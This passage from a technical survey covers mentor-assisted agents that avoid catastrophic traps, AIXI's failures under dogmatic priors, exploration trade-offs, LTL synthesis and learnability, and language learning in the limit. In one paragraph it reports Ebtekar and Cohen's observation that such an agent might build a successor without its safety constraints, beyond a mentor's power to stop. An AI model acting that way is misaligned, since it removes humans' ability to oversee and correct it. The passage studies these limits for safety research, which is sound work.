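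The universal prior makes the agent wary of events that are easy to describe. If a short program can recognize an event that hasn't happened yet, a slightly longer program can match the true environment until the event and then predict rewards of −L forever. No observation before the event can rule this program out. If such programs have a combined weight of 2^(−20) and L is at least 2.1 million, an action that triggers the event has an expected value of −1 or less, so the agent won't take it. In general, if L exceeds 2^(K + c), where K is the event's complexity and c is a constant, the agent won't trigger the event until a mentor has.

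This protection can require a lot of help. The expected number of steps on which the agent defers for safety is at most

L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w),

where w is the prior weight of the true environment. With L = 2.1 million, γ = 0.99 and w = 2^(−100), the limit is about 15 billion. The true number may be far smaller, and the limit doesn't grow with time, but it doubles with each extra bit in the complexity of the event.

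To learn, the agent also hands control to a mentor at random times. With γ = 0.99, the schedule in the proof sets the probability of a handover at 1% at the millionth step, and the mentor then acts for about 230 steps, so mentors are still in control about 70% of the time. By the trillionth step, their share falls to about 4%. Over T steps, the agent does about as well as the best mentor it regularly consults, except on a number of steps that grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3).

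Each mentor has to know a safe action in the situation at hand but does not have to recognize every dangerous one. This can be difficult because a mentor may inherit a situation that another policy created. Ebtekar and Cohen also note that no program can implement the agent, and that the agent can't tell good novelties from bad ones, so it may never achieve anything beyond its mentors. They add that it might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor might then be unable to stop the successor.

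### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) do not use a prior over environments in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They want the agent's total probability of catastrophe to be barely higher than its mentor's. Small risks add up. An agent that runs a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe at each step has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving a million steps.

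Their main assumption, local generalization, is that the mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. The extra risk must be at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. They prove that under this assumption alone, if the share of steps on which the agent asks goes to zero, its worst-case chance of catastrophe approaches certainty, even with a perfectly safe mentor.

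Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and this range is split into 10,000 equal sections, each with its own safe action. The wrong action has a risk of 1 in 20,000 in the middle of a section, falling to zero at the edges. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It will be wrong about 450,000 times, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000.

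The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is easy enough to learn. A finite VC dimension is enough, provided that situations aren't too concentrated in a few places. A finite Littlestone dimension is also enough. This stricter measure limits a learner's mistakes even if an opponent picks every situation. The agent then uses exponential weights to predict the mentor's action and asks at random times to check its predictions. It also asks when the current situation is too far from every recorded situation in which the mentor took the action the agent now predicts. Only situations in which this distance rule led it to ask are recorded. The predictions are seldom wrong, and the distance rule makes each mistake nearly harmless. As the number of steps grows, both the total extra risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks go to zero.

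In 2025 Plaut and colleagues extended this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Their theorem covers Markov decision processes with traps and infinitely many states, where the agent gets only one attempt. Kosoy's theorem applies only to finitely many states, so with enough time an agent could ask about each one. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's reward per step at least nearly matches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks the mentor goes to zero. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal or even safe, but the agent may then do no better than the mentor.

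The number of requests depends heavily on n, the number of measurements that describe a situation. Over T steps, it grows as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

Ignoring constants, this is about 32,000 requests in a million steps if n = 1, and about 530,000 if n = 10. With ten measurements, the agent would need about 10^44 steps before requests fell to 1% of steps.

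## A universal agent with a badly chosen prior

Unlike the agents in the last section, AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, has no mentor to keep it out of traps. It predicts using Solomonoff's mixture of all programs and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. A bad choice of universal computer can lock AIXI into a poor policy forever, although Hutter expected it to be universally optimal.

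### How AIXI chooses and what it learns

AIXI's next action is the action a that maximizes

max_π Σ_ν w(ν | h) × V_ν^π(ha).

Here h is the history, and w(ν | h) is the weight of environment ν after updating on h. V_ν^π(ha) is the expected future reward in ν if the agent takes action a and then follows policy π. Later rewards count for less, and the value lies between 0 and 1. The sum runs over all environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and the starting weights are a universal prior.

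The formula selects one policy for all environments. If AIXI gives the two-door environments L and R weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it opens the left door, expects a reward of 0.6, and gets nothing if the environment is R. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the precise sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior. Other agents can still do better in particular environments.

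No program can run AIXI. Leike proved that no program can even produce guesses that eventually settle on AIXI's actions, because it may never become clear whether two actions have equal expected reward. A program can produce such guesses for an agent whose expected reward is as close to AIXI's as we like.

Hutter proved that AIXI learns to predict the results of its own actions. As the history grows, the reward it expects from its policy approaches the policy's true expected reward, with probability 1. The proof follows the one for sequence prediction, because a fixed policy turns the interaction into a sequence for AIXI to predict.

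The theorem does not cover actions that AIXI doesn't take. Suppose AIXI has two levers and always pulls the left one, which gives a reward of 0.5. After a million pulls, it predicts the left lever's rewards accurately. But two environments that differ only in whether the right lever gives a reward of 1 or 0 assigned the same probabilities to everything AIXI saw, so their relative weights have not changed.

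If a different policy had pulled both levers, AIXI could have learned from the record. Hutter also proved that AIXI can learn to act optimally from the histories that some exploring policy produces if any policy can. Leike points out that this theorem has caused confusion, because those histories come from the exploring policy, not from AIXI's own behaviour.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much damage these untested beliefs can do. They construct what they call a dogmatic prior:

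1. Choose any computable policy π, such as "always pull the left lever", and any universal mixture ξ.
2. Define a punishing environment. While the agent follows π, this environment produces inputs with the same probabilities as ξ. If the agent ever departs from π, the reward is 0 from then on.
3. Choose a small number ε. Build a new mixture that gives the punishing environment a weight of ½ and gives ξ a weight of ε/2.

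The new mixture is still universal, because it contains ξ and therefore gives some weight to every environment that ξ does. With ε = 0.1, the two weights are 0.5 and 0.05, which rescale to about 0.91 and 0.09.

Following π never changes these weights. Both parts of the mixture assign the same probability to each input, so updating multiplies both weights by the same factor. After a trillion steps, the agent still assigns 91% probability to the punishing environment.

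The agent then compares two options. If it follows π, it expects the same reward from both parts of the mixture. If it departs, it gets 0 in the punishing environment and at most 1 otherwise, so departing is worth at most

0.91 × 0 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.09.

In general, the limit is ε/(1 + ε). The agent therefore follows π as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. If the left lever gives a reward of 0.2 and the right one gives 1, the agent pulls the left one forever and gets 0.8 less per step than it could. A single pull of the right lever would rule out the punishing environment, but under this prior the risk of punishment outweighs the expected gain.

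A trainer could force the agent to pull the right lever once. But we could have built the prior so that the punishment applies only to departures after the first million steps. Nothing that happened during those steps would reduce the weight the agent gives to the punishment hypothesis.

A smaller ε makes the agent follow the prescribed policy more closely. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy π, even one that does nothing, some universal prior makes AIXI's expected reward, measured from the start, as close as we like to π's in every environment.

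They also apply the prior to prediction. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. For example, the sequence might be 111…, while π repeats the guesses 0, 0, 1. With a small enough ε, AIXI follows π and is right a third of the time, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time. This happens even if the agent sees every bit and knows that the next will be a 1, because it expects to lose all future reward if it departs from π's guesses.

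### Why a small constant matters more in action

By the invariance theorem, changing the universal computer changes a predictor's log loss by at most a constant. For the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1, the old computer's programs are only about four bits longer on the new computer, so a predictor's total loss over an infinite sequence would increase by at most about four bits. An agent using the same prior, however, can lose most of its reward at every step.

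A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, so a hypothesis that keeps making bad predictions keeps losing weight. The hypothesis of a punishing environment is wrong only about what follows a departure from π, and the agent never departs, so its data never refute the hypothesis. The rigged computer V, described earlier, needed a thousand-bit translator to cause a thousand errors in prediction, but four bits are enough to make an acting agent fail permanently.

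Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no invariance theorem. They suggest treating the computers in their proofs as unnatural, but the dogmatic one can pass Rathmanner and Hutter's test, which requires short translators in both directions. The dogmatic computer needs four bits to interpret the ordinary one. To interpret the dogmatic computer, the ordinary one needs roughly a description of itself, π and ε, which is also short if π is "do nothing".

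With an ordinary programming language, the problem would probably be milder. A program that punishes departures from a rule has to contain that rule, so it is longer than the same program without the punishment. If the rule takes 20 bits, the punishing version has about a millionth of the other's weight. But this argument works only if we know which languages are ordinary.

### Priors that leave nothing to choose

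Leike and Hutter's indifference prior applies to an agent that cares only about its first m steps. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The new computer begins by reading m random bits. Wherever a bit is 1, it flips the agent's action at that step before passing it to the original computer. The agent doesn't know the random bits, so each of its actions is equally likely to count as a 0 or a 1. Its choices therefore don't affect its expected reward, and every policy is optimal.

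This construction is less worrying than the dogmatic prior, because the new computer needs m extra bits to run the old one's programs. The construction also fails if the agent's lifetime increases while the computer stays the same.

Leike's thesis adds a prior that defeats AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that runs only programs with a proof that they do not overstate their expected reward. The prior is defined by a modified universal computer that searches for a contradiction in the formal system used for these proofs, and would output an impossibly high value if it found one. If the formal system is consistent, the modified computer never finds a contradiction and behaves exactly like the original. But by Gödel's theorem, the system cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that any program does not overstate its expected reward, and AIXItl has no programs to run.

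### Rigging an intelligence score

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed to measure an agent's intelligence by its average performance over all computable environments:

score of π = Σ_ν w_ν × V_ν^π,

where w_ν is the starting weight of ν under a universal prior, and V_ν^π is the expected reward of π in ν from the first step. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, as long as the measure and the agent use the same prior.

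If AIXI and the score use different priors, AIXI's score can be close to the lowest possible. A policy that minimizes reward has the lowest score. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 459 steps carry 99% of the weight, so a table of that policy's actions for every history within those steps gives a computable policy with nearly the same score. A dogmatic prior can then make AIXI follow the table.

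We can also keep the agent fixed and change the measure. Suppose AIXI's first action is to press a red button. We can define an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever to any agent that presses red first and 1 forever to any other. If this environment has 99% of the weight and an ordinary universal mixture has the rest, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every policy that starts with another action scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter use a similar method to find a measure on which doing nothing has almost the highest score.

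A natural choice is a symmetric prior that gives random behaviour a score of ½, as Legg and Joel Veness proposed in 2013. This rules out some lopsided measures, including the one with the red button, but many priors have this symmetry.

### Every policy has an environment that favours it

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, whichever universal computer it uses. But, as mentioned earlier, so is every other policy if the class contains all computable environments. For deterministic policies, Leike and Hutter's proof runs as follows:

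1. Suppose π is not Pareto optimal, so some policy σ does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere.
2. The two policies must then differ after some finite history that both can produce. Say π goes left there and σ goes right.
3. Define an environment that reproduces the inputs in this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent goes left, and 0 forever if it goes right.
4. In this environment π does better than σ, which contradicts step 1.

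The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program needs to store only one finite history and one action. The same argument works for much smaller classes, as long as they contain environments of this kind.

### The agent that stops looking

A sensible choice of computer could avoid the dogmatic prior, but no choice guarantees that AIXI's average shortfall goes to zero, a property called weak asymptotic optimality. Lattimore and Hutter recount that Hutter had conjectured that AIXI has this property, but *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (Orseau, 2010) refuted the conjecture for every fixed prior.

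Leike's version of the proof uses an environment with two actions, working and searching. Working earns a reward of ½ at every step. Searching starts a trip that earns nothing, and the trips get longer over time. A trip that starts at step t lasts long enough that all rewards after it have a discounted value of at most 1/t. With a discount factor of 0.99, a trip that starts at step 1,000 takes about 690 steps.

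1. Suppose this environment starts with a weight of 0.001. It is deterministic, so as long as it is the true one, its weight never falls.
2. Always working is worth ½ in this environment. The agent's estimate of its best option is therefore never below 0.001 × ½ = 0.0005.
3. Suppose the agent goes searching infinitely often. After step 2,000, the true value of starting a trip is below 0.0005. The agent's estimate of its own future reward approaches the truth, so on some later trip the estimate also falls below 0.0005, which contradicts step 2.
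4. The agent must therefore stop searching at some point. Consider a second environment that is identical until then, but in which searching afterwards earns 1 at every step. The agent never finds out, and its expected future reward stays ½ below the best possible.

Orseau calls this the "good enough" effect. The agent decides its current rewards are good enough and further exploration isn't worth it. This argument rules out a guarantee for all computable environments. It does not show that a sensible prior fails in environments anyone is likely to meet, because the environment in step 4 depends on the prior.

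Sunehag and Hutter (2012) point out in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* that a Bayesian agent can fail even with a finite list of deterministic environments that all have positive weight, so AIXI's problem also isn't caused by having too many hypotheses. For example, suppose a safe button always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky button gives 1 forever in environment A, but in environment B it leads to a trap that gives 0 forever. If A has a weight of 0.4 and B has the rest, the risky button's expected reward is 0.4 per step, which is less than 0.5, so the agent always presses the safe button. If the environment is A, the agent gets only half the available reward.

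The Bayesian agent is safe from a bad prior only if the class of environments rules out such permanent consequences. Hutter proved that the agent becomes optimal if its prior covers only Markov decision processes in which it can always return to every state, and if it plans further and further ahead over time. Leike notes that the second condition matters. If the agent always plans the same distance ahead, a dogmatic prior can still trap it, because a long enough punishment looks permanent.

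### The price of exploring more

Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis that fits the data until new data contradict it. They proved that such agents eventually act optimally in any environment from a finite class of deterministic environments. They also extended the approach to random environments and to compact classes, which finitely many environments can approximate as closely as we like.

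In the two-button example, an optimistic agent presses the risky button. It earns 1 per step in A and falls into the trap in B. It counts as asymptotically optimal even in B. But if A has a weight of 0.4, the agent's expected reward is 0.4, compared with 0.5 for the Bayesian agent.

BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore described in 2013, mostly behaves like AIXI. When the expected information gain from exploring is high enough, it explores for a whole planning horizon. It is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, whichever universal computer it uses, provided its planning horizon grows more slowly than its age. Leike and Hutter consider this much exploration excessive, because BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

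Exploration can be wasteful even where nothing is dangerous. In a version of Leike's example with 1,001 levers, the first lever gives a reward of 0.999, one of the others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Over 1,000 pulls, an agent that always chooses the first lever loses a total of 1 compared with always choosing the best lever. Thompson sampling, which repeatedly samples an environment from its current beliefs and acts as if it were the true one, tries the unknown levers until it finds the best one and loses about 500.

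*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses a much simpler kind of exploration. Its agent, AIQI, has no model of its environment. It predicts its own future reward after each possible action and takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small fixed probability it acts at random instead. Kim and Lee prove that, with probability 1, AIQI's shortfall from the best possible future reward eventually stays below any ε chosen in advance. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2020 that simple random exploration works only in a much more restricted set of environments. AIQI never stops exploring, so it keeps trying every short plan by chance, but this also leaves it with a small permanent shortfall.

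With a discount factor of 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the proof allows one random action in every 10,000 steps. Even this rate can be dangerous. If one of two actions always leads to a trap, the agent's chance of avoiding it for 100,000 steps is below 1%. The proof also requires the agent's hypotheses to include a correct account of its own future rewards, which depend on how it will behave. AIQI can also fail to learn from another agent's record where AIXI would succeed, because AIQI may learn to predict the other agent's rewards instead of its own.

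### Later definitions of success

In 2016 Leike compared several optimality criteria and found that asymptotic optimality was the only one that was achievable in general environments, ruled out some policies, and did not depend on a prior. He still considered the search for a good criterion unfinished, because asymptotic optimality does not penalize an agent for falling into a trap or for any finite delay.

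Later work has not resolved this problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still cites the dogmatic prior as a reason why AIXI may never come to act optimally. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to goals other than reward, and acknowledges that objective guarantees are hard to prove for agents that must succeed in such a wide range of environments. Ebtekar and Cohen's finite-time bound avoids the difficulty only by comparing the agent with its mentors instead of the best possible policy.

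Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, change the comparison in a different way. They argue that falling short of the optimum need not be harmful, so they compare the agent's performance with two other values:

- The baseline value is the expected reward if nobody deploys the agent.
- The orthogonal value is the expected reward if the world follows a very simple random course that has nothing to do with what people want.

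An agent that performs below the baseline does harm, but the harm may be as minor as a broken vase. How severe it is depends on how far performance has fallen from the baseline towards the orthogonal value. If the baseline is 0.7 and the orthogonal value is 0.1, an agent that achieves 0.4 has fallen halfway.

By this standard, an agent whose dogmatic prior makes it do nothing is useless but not catastrophic, because it performs about as well as the baseline. Giving the agent a strange prior also can't improve its score, because the expectations use the designer's uncertainty about the world, not the agent's. But the score is still an average, so an agent that causes a disaster in some environment could score well if the designer considers that environment very unlikely.

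The definition still depends somewhat on the choice of programming language, because the simple random course is the one with the shortest description. Marklund and colleagues consider this unimportant because, in their view, the course only has to be very simple and unrelated to human preferences, and many languages would provide one.

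## Tasks stated as a condition on the whole stream of inputs

The agents in the last two sections collect numerical rewards. Some tasks are easier to state as a condition that the whole infinite stream of inputs must meet. Suppose an agent sees a red, green or white light at every step. Three such tasks are to see green at least once, to never see red, and to see green infinitely often.

In the first task, a single green light proves success, but no finite stretch of inputs proves failure, because green might still come. In the second, a single red light proves failure, but no finite stretch proves success. In the third, no finite stretch can prove success or failure.

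Computer scientists write such tasks in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 to specify how programs should behave. LTL adds a few operators to ordinary logic, including F ("eventually"), G ("always") and X ("at the next step").

| Task | In LTL | Can a finite stretch prove success? | Can it prove failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| See green at some point | F green | Yes | No |
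| Never see red | G not red | No | Yes |
| See green again and again | G F green | No | No |
| See green in the first two steps | green or X green | Yes | Yes |

The last task is finitary, meaning that its outcome is always settled within some fixed number of steps. This definition comes from *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021). Whether an agent can guarantee success depends on this classification in some settings and hardly at all in others.

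### A hostile opponent with known rules

Suppose the agent knows the rules, and an opponent picks each input to make the agent fail. David Gale and Frank Stewart introduced games of this kind in 1953. *A formalization of Borel determinacy in Lean* (Manthe, 2025) gives the standard definition. Two players take turns forever, and each sees all earlier moves. The first player wins if the infinite sequence of moves belongs to a fixed set, and otherwise the second player wins. A winning strategy is one that wins whatever the other player does. The game is determined if one of the players has a winning strategy.

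Determinacy reverses the order of the quantifiers. If the agent has no winning strategy, each of its policies is defeated by some opponent. If the game is also determined, a single opponent defeats all of them. The single-press game with two buttons has no such opponent, because neither wiring defeats both policies. In that game, the agent can't see which wiring its rival chose. If the rival instead chooses the wiring after seeing the press, the game is determined and the rival wins.

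Determinacy has a short proof for "never see red". A position is lost if the opponent has a winning strategy from there. Suppose the starting position is not lost.

1. From a position that is not lost, the agent always has a move to another one that is not lost. If every move led to a lost position, the opponent would already have a winning strategy.
2. The opponent can't move from a position that is not lost to a lost one, for the same reason.
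3. The agent can therefore avoid lost positions forever. Any position where red has appeared is lost, so red never appears.

The same proof with the roles exchanged covers the task "see green at some point", because the opponent's task is then to keep green from ever appearing. But avoiding lost positions is not enough to see green. If the agent can either wait or press a button that always produces green, waiting never leads to a lost position, but an agent that waits forever never sees green.

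Gale and Stewart proved determinacy for tasks where, whenever a run succeeds, finitely many steps are enough to show it, and for tasks where the same holds for failure. In 1975 Donald Martin extended this to all Borel conditions. These are the conditions we can build from ones about finitely many steps by repeatedly negating them and joining countable lists of them with "or". Every LTL task is a Borel condition.

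Martin's method replaces the game with a larger one that ends sooner. In Manthe's outline for the simplest case, the first player makes a move and announces a set of rules restricting all their later moves. The second player then either names a finite continuation, allowed by those rules, after which they are certain to win, or announces restrictions of their own under which they are certain to lose. Either way, two moves settle the winner, and a winning strategy for the larger game translates into one for the original. More complicated conditions require repeating this construction, and each repetition enormously enlarges the set of possible moves. Harvey Friedman had shown in 1971 that any proof must use such large sets. Manthe checked the theorem in the proof assistant Lean with about 5,000 lines of code.

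Some games are not determined. We can construct one by going through all the strategies of both players in some order. For each strategy, we pick an unassigned play that it allows and count that play as a loss for the player using the strategy. Such a play is always available, so every strategy has at least one loss. The construction needs the axiom of choice, and it produces a patternless set of plays, unlike any task someone would write down.

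### Computing a winning program

Determinacy guarantees that one side can win, but doesn't tell us which side or how. The logician Alonzo Church asked for an algorithm that takes a task and either writes a program that always achieves it or reports that no such program exists. *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems* (2025) recounts how Büchi and Landweber proved that this problem is solvable. For LTL tasks, Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2021), in *Best-Effort Synthesis*, describe the standard method:

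1. Translate the task into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the stream. Each state has a number, and the stream meets the condition if the smallest number that keeps recurring is even. For "see green again and again", two states are enough, numbered 0 (the last light was green) and 1 (it was not).
2. Turn the automaton into a game. At each step the opponent picks an input, the agent picks an action, and the automaton moves to its next state.
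3. Work out from which states the agent can win, and what it should do in each.

The resulting program needs only finite memory, because its next action depends only on the automaton's state and the latest input. But the automaton's size can grow doubly exponentially with the length n of the task, and a function such as 2^(2^n) already exceeds 10^308 at n = 10. Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that every general method needs doubly exponential time in the worst case.

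*Positional Properties in Temporal Logic* (2026) still describes the amount of computation required as a major obstacle to practical use. According to *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (2025), the two main successes so far use restricted languages. One is limited to tasks of roughly the form "if these events keep recurring, those must keep recurring too", and the other is limited to tasks about finite runs.

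### Assumptions that make a task winnable

If the agent can't win, it may still win against a more limited opponent. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, give an example from hardware design. A circuit receives the signals "request" and "cancel" and can send the signal "grant". It has two rules to follow:

- After every request, it must send a grant at some later step.
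- It must not send a grant immediately after a cancel or another grant.

The environment can defeat any circuit by sending a request at the first step and a cancel at every step. Assuming that the environment never cancels makes the task winnable, but a circuit designed under that assumption could ignore the cancel signal. A weaker assumption is that after every request, there is at least one later step without a cancel. The circuit can then wait for such a step and send its grant at the next one.

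A small change in wording can make the task impossible. Suppose the step without a cancel may be the same step as the request. The environment sends a request without a cancel, and the circuit must decide whether to grant it at the next step. If the circuit doesn't grant it then, the environment cancels from that step on, and the request is never granted. If the circuit does grant it, the environment sends a second request at the same step as the grant, again without a cancel, and cancels at every step after that. The circuit can't grant twice in a row, so the second request is never granted.

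Chatterjee and colleagues wanted the weakest possible assumption about the environment, but there is generally no unique weakest one. Their algorithm first forbids a minimal set of the environment's moves. It then requires the environment to keep making certain other moves if it keeps having the chance. Finding the smallest set of these requirements is NP-hard, so the algorithm looks for a set from which no requirement can be removed.

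An assumption can also make the task too easy, because a program that has to achieve its task only when the assumption holds may succeed by forcing the environment to break the assumption. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore require that the environment be able to keep to the assumption whatever the program does. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) builds this into the definition by treating an assumption as a nonempty set of environment strategies. The assumption is then an environment class, and a winning program is guaranteed to achieve its task against every member. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) points out that the program has no guarantee if the environment violates the assumption.

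### Doing one's best when no strategy wins

When no winning strategy exists, standard algorithms return nothing. Aminof and colleagues instead look for a best-effort strategy. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy succeeds against all the same environments and at least one more. A best-effort strategy always exists, and finding one has the same worst-case complexity as ordinary synthesis. If a winning strategy exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones.

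*LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) describes what a best-effort strategy does after each history:

- If the agent can now force success, it does so.
- If success depends on the environment's cooperation, the agent succeeds if the environment cooperates.
- If success is impossible, the agent may take any legal action.

A best-effort strategy therefore takes advantage of an opponent's mistakes, which matters if the environment is indifferent and not hostile.

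This criterion is Pareto optimality for tasks that an agent either achieves or fails. As Leike found for rewards, it can be too weak to exclude any policy. If the task is to see green and the environment may do anything, every policy is best-effort, since some environment shows green only to agents that follow that policy. The criterion is more useful if the task also restricts the agent's actions, as in the circuit example. Even with no assumption about the environment, a circuit that never sends a grant is not best-effort. A circuit that grants as soon as the rules allow is best-effort, but so is one that waits ten steps longer than necessary. In the single-press game, only an assumption about the wiring could justify preferring left or right.

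### An unknown random environment

Now suppose that nobody is trying to make the agent fail, but the agent doesn't know how the environment works. Yang and colleagues study Markov decision processes with a finite number of states and unknown probabilities. The agent practises for N steps and then has to commit to a policy. While practising, it can go back to the start whenever it likes, so no mistake is permanent. A task is learnable if the same N is enough for every environment with a given number of states and actions. After those N steps, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent must choose a policy whose chance of success is within ε of the best possible.

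They proved that an LTL task is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary. None of the three tasks at the start of this section is finitary.

A white room with two buttons shows why "see green at some point" fails. Each press of the good button has probability p of moving the agent permanently to a green room, and each press of the bad button has the same probability of moving it permanently to a red room. Otherwise nothing happens. The good button is on the left in environment A and on the right in environment B. An agent that knows which button is good can press it until it works, so it succeeds with probability 1, however small p is.

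1. During N practice presses, the probability that nothing happens is at least (1 − p)^N.
2. If nothing happens, A and B look identical. A policy's chances of success in A and B add up to at most 1, so it can't be close to optimal in both.
3. In at least one of the two environments, the agent therefore ends up with a bad policy with probability at least ½ × (1 − p)^N. Keeping this at or below δ requires

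N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, the agent needs at least 161 presses if p is 0.01, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Any number of presses fixed in advance is too few if p is small enough. In any one environment, an agent that keeps practising will eventually find the good button with probability 1, but it can't know beforehand how long this will take.

A deadline removes the difficulty. Suppose the task is to reach the green room within ten presses, and p is one in a trillion. Even the best policy succeeds about once in 100 billion attempts, so choosing the wrong button barely changes the chance of success.

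"Never see red" fails in the same two environments. To prove the general result, Yang and colleagues show that every non-finitary task has a repeating stream whose outcome a change can reverse after any number of repetitions. Endless white fails the first task, but a green light at any point would turn failure into success. In the third task, switching from endless green to endless white would turn success into failure. An environment that is very likely to keep repeating such a stream can take the place of the white room in the proof.

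Yang and colleagues also tested several published learning algorithms on the two-button example, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The algorithms eventually learned the right policy, but they needed more practice as p fell.

Some additional knowledge can restore the guarantee. If the agent knows that p is at least 0.01, it can press 161 times, guess if nothing has happened, and be right with probability at least 90%. More generally, one earlier algorithm has a guarantee for LTL tasks if the user states the smallest nonzero transition probability in the environment. Another approach reports a bound on how far its policy is from optimal after the available practice, but this bound may be no tighter than "somewhere between 0 and 1".

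### Scores that depend little on the distant future

A third approach is to change the task. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, consider any function that gives infinite histories a score. They call it uniformly continuous if, for every ε, there is a horizon H such that any two histories with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Every such objective is learnable:

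1. Choose H for the desired accuracy.
2. Replace the score of each history with the score of its first H steps followed by some fixed continuation. This changes no score by more than ε.
3. Apply an existing algorithm for tasks that end after H steps, and treat each partial history as a separate state.

If a program can compute the score to any desired accuracy, the score is uniformly continuous and another program can calculate H. A program can then also do the learning. This covers discounted rewards and "reward machines", in which a small automaton lets the reward depend on earlier events. The theorem is consistent with the one for LTL, because a score that is always 0 or 1 is uniformly continuous exactly when a fixed number of steps determines it.

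For example, we could replace "see green at some point" with a score of 0.99^t if green first appears at step t, and 0 if it never does. After 459 steps without green, the score can no longer exceed 0.01, so the new task is learnable. But it is learnable because late successes add almost nothing to the score. If p is one in a trillion, even the best policy has an expected score of about one in ten billion, so an agent that always presses the bad button counts as close to optimal.

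A learnable objective may still be impractical to learn. With 20 states, 4 actions and a horizon of 459 steps, the construction in the proof must allow for about 10^873 histories. Much faster methods exist for ordinary discounted rewards. Yang and colleagues also show that uniform continuity is sufficient but not necessary for learnability, though they know of no objective in earlier work that is learnable without it.

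### Naming an unknown language

In the third setting, an adversary chooses the inputs, and the learner has no influence on them. The adversary secretly picks a language, meaning an infinite set of sentences, from a list of candidates that the learner knows. It then presents only sentences from that language, one by one and in any order, as long as every sentence in the language eventually appears. It never tells the learner whether an answer is right.

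In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked whether a learner could name the language in the limit, meaning that after finitely many wrong guesses it would always be right. He proved that this is impossible even for the regular languages, those that a machine with finite memory can recognize.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, give a proof that uses numbers in place of sentences. In a simplified version, the candidates are "all integers" and, for each integer a, "all integers from a upwards". The adversary proceeds as follows:

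1. List 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 upwards". The learner must do this at some point, because otherwise the adversary could continue forever and the learner would never name the right language.
2. Add −1, then continue upwards until the learner guesses "from −1 upwards".
3. Add −2 and continue in the same way forever.

The adversary ends up listing every integer, so the right answer is "all integers", but the learner has given a wrong answer infinitely often. The proof holds however much computing power the learner has. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which classes avoid the problem. They include every finite class, but many simple infinite classes are excluded.

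Gold also studied learners that see the inputs and outputs of an unknown function, and proved that no algorithm can identify every computable function from such examples. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) shows that the task becomes possible if each example also includes a rough upper limit on how long the computation took. The learner can then reject programs that never finish, which it otherwise can't tell apart from slow ones.

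### Producing new sentences

In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's version of the task, the learner has to produce new sentences from the language instead of naming it. It succeeds if, from some point on, every sentence it produces belongs to the language and is one the adversary hasn't yet shown. They proved that a single algorithm achieves this for every countable class of infinite languages, whatever order the adversary presents the sentences in.

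In the integer example, the learner can add 1 to the largest number it has seen, without ever finding out whether the language has a lowest number. More generally, whenever all the candidate languages that fit the data share an unseen sentence, the learner can safely produce that sentence.

But the candidates may have only the sentences already shown in common. Suppose each candidate is an evenly spaced sequence, such as 5, 8, 11, ..., plus any finite set of other numbers. All the numbers shown so far could belong to the finite set, so no further number is certain to be valid. The learner can still take the two largest numbers it has seen and continue with the same spacing. Because the set of other numbers is finite, the two largest numbers shown will eventually both come from the sequence, and the learner's outputs will be valid from then on.

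Another natural method is to take the first candidate on the list that fits and to produce sentences from it. This fails if that candidate contains the whole true language and other sentences besides, because no valid sentence will ever rule it out. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general method avoids this problem:

1. At step t, take the first t candidates and discard any that lack a sentence the adversary has shown.
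2. Of those left, keep only the candidates that are subsets of every earlier one left on the list. They call these "critical".
3. Produce an unseen sentence from the last critical candidate.

Only finitely many candidates come before the true language on the list. If one of them doesn't contain the whole true language, the adversary will eventually show a sentence it lacks, and the learner will discard it. Once all of these are gone, the true language is always critical. Each critical candidate is a subset of the one before it, so the last one is the true language or a subset of it, and every sentence in it is valid.

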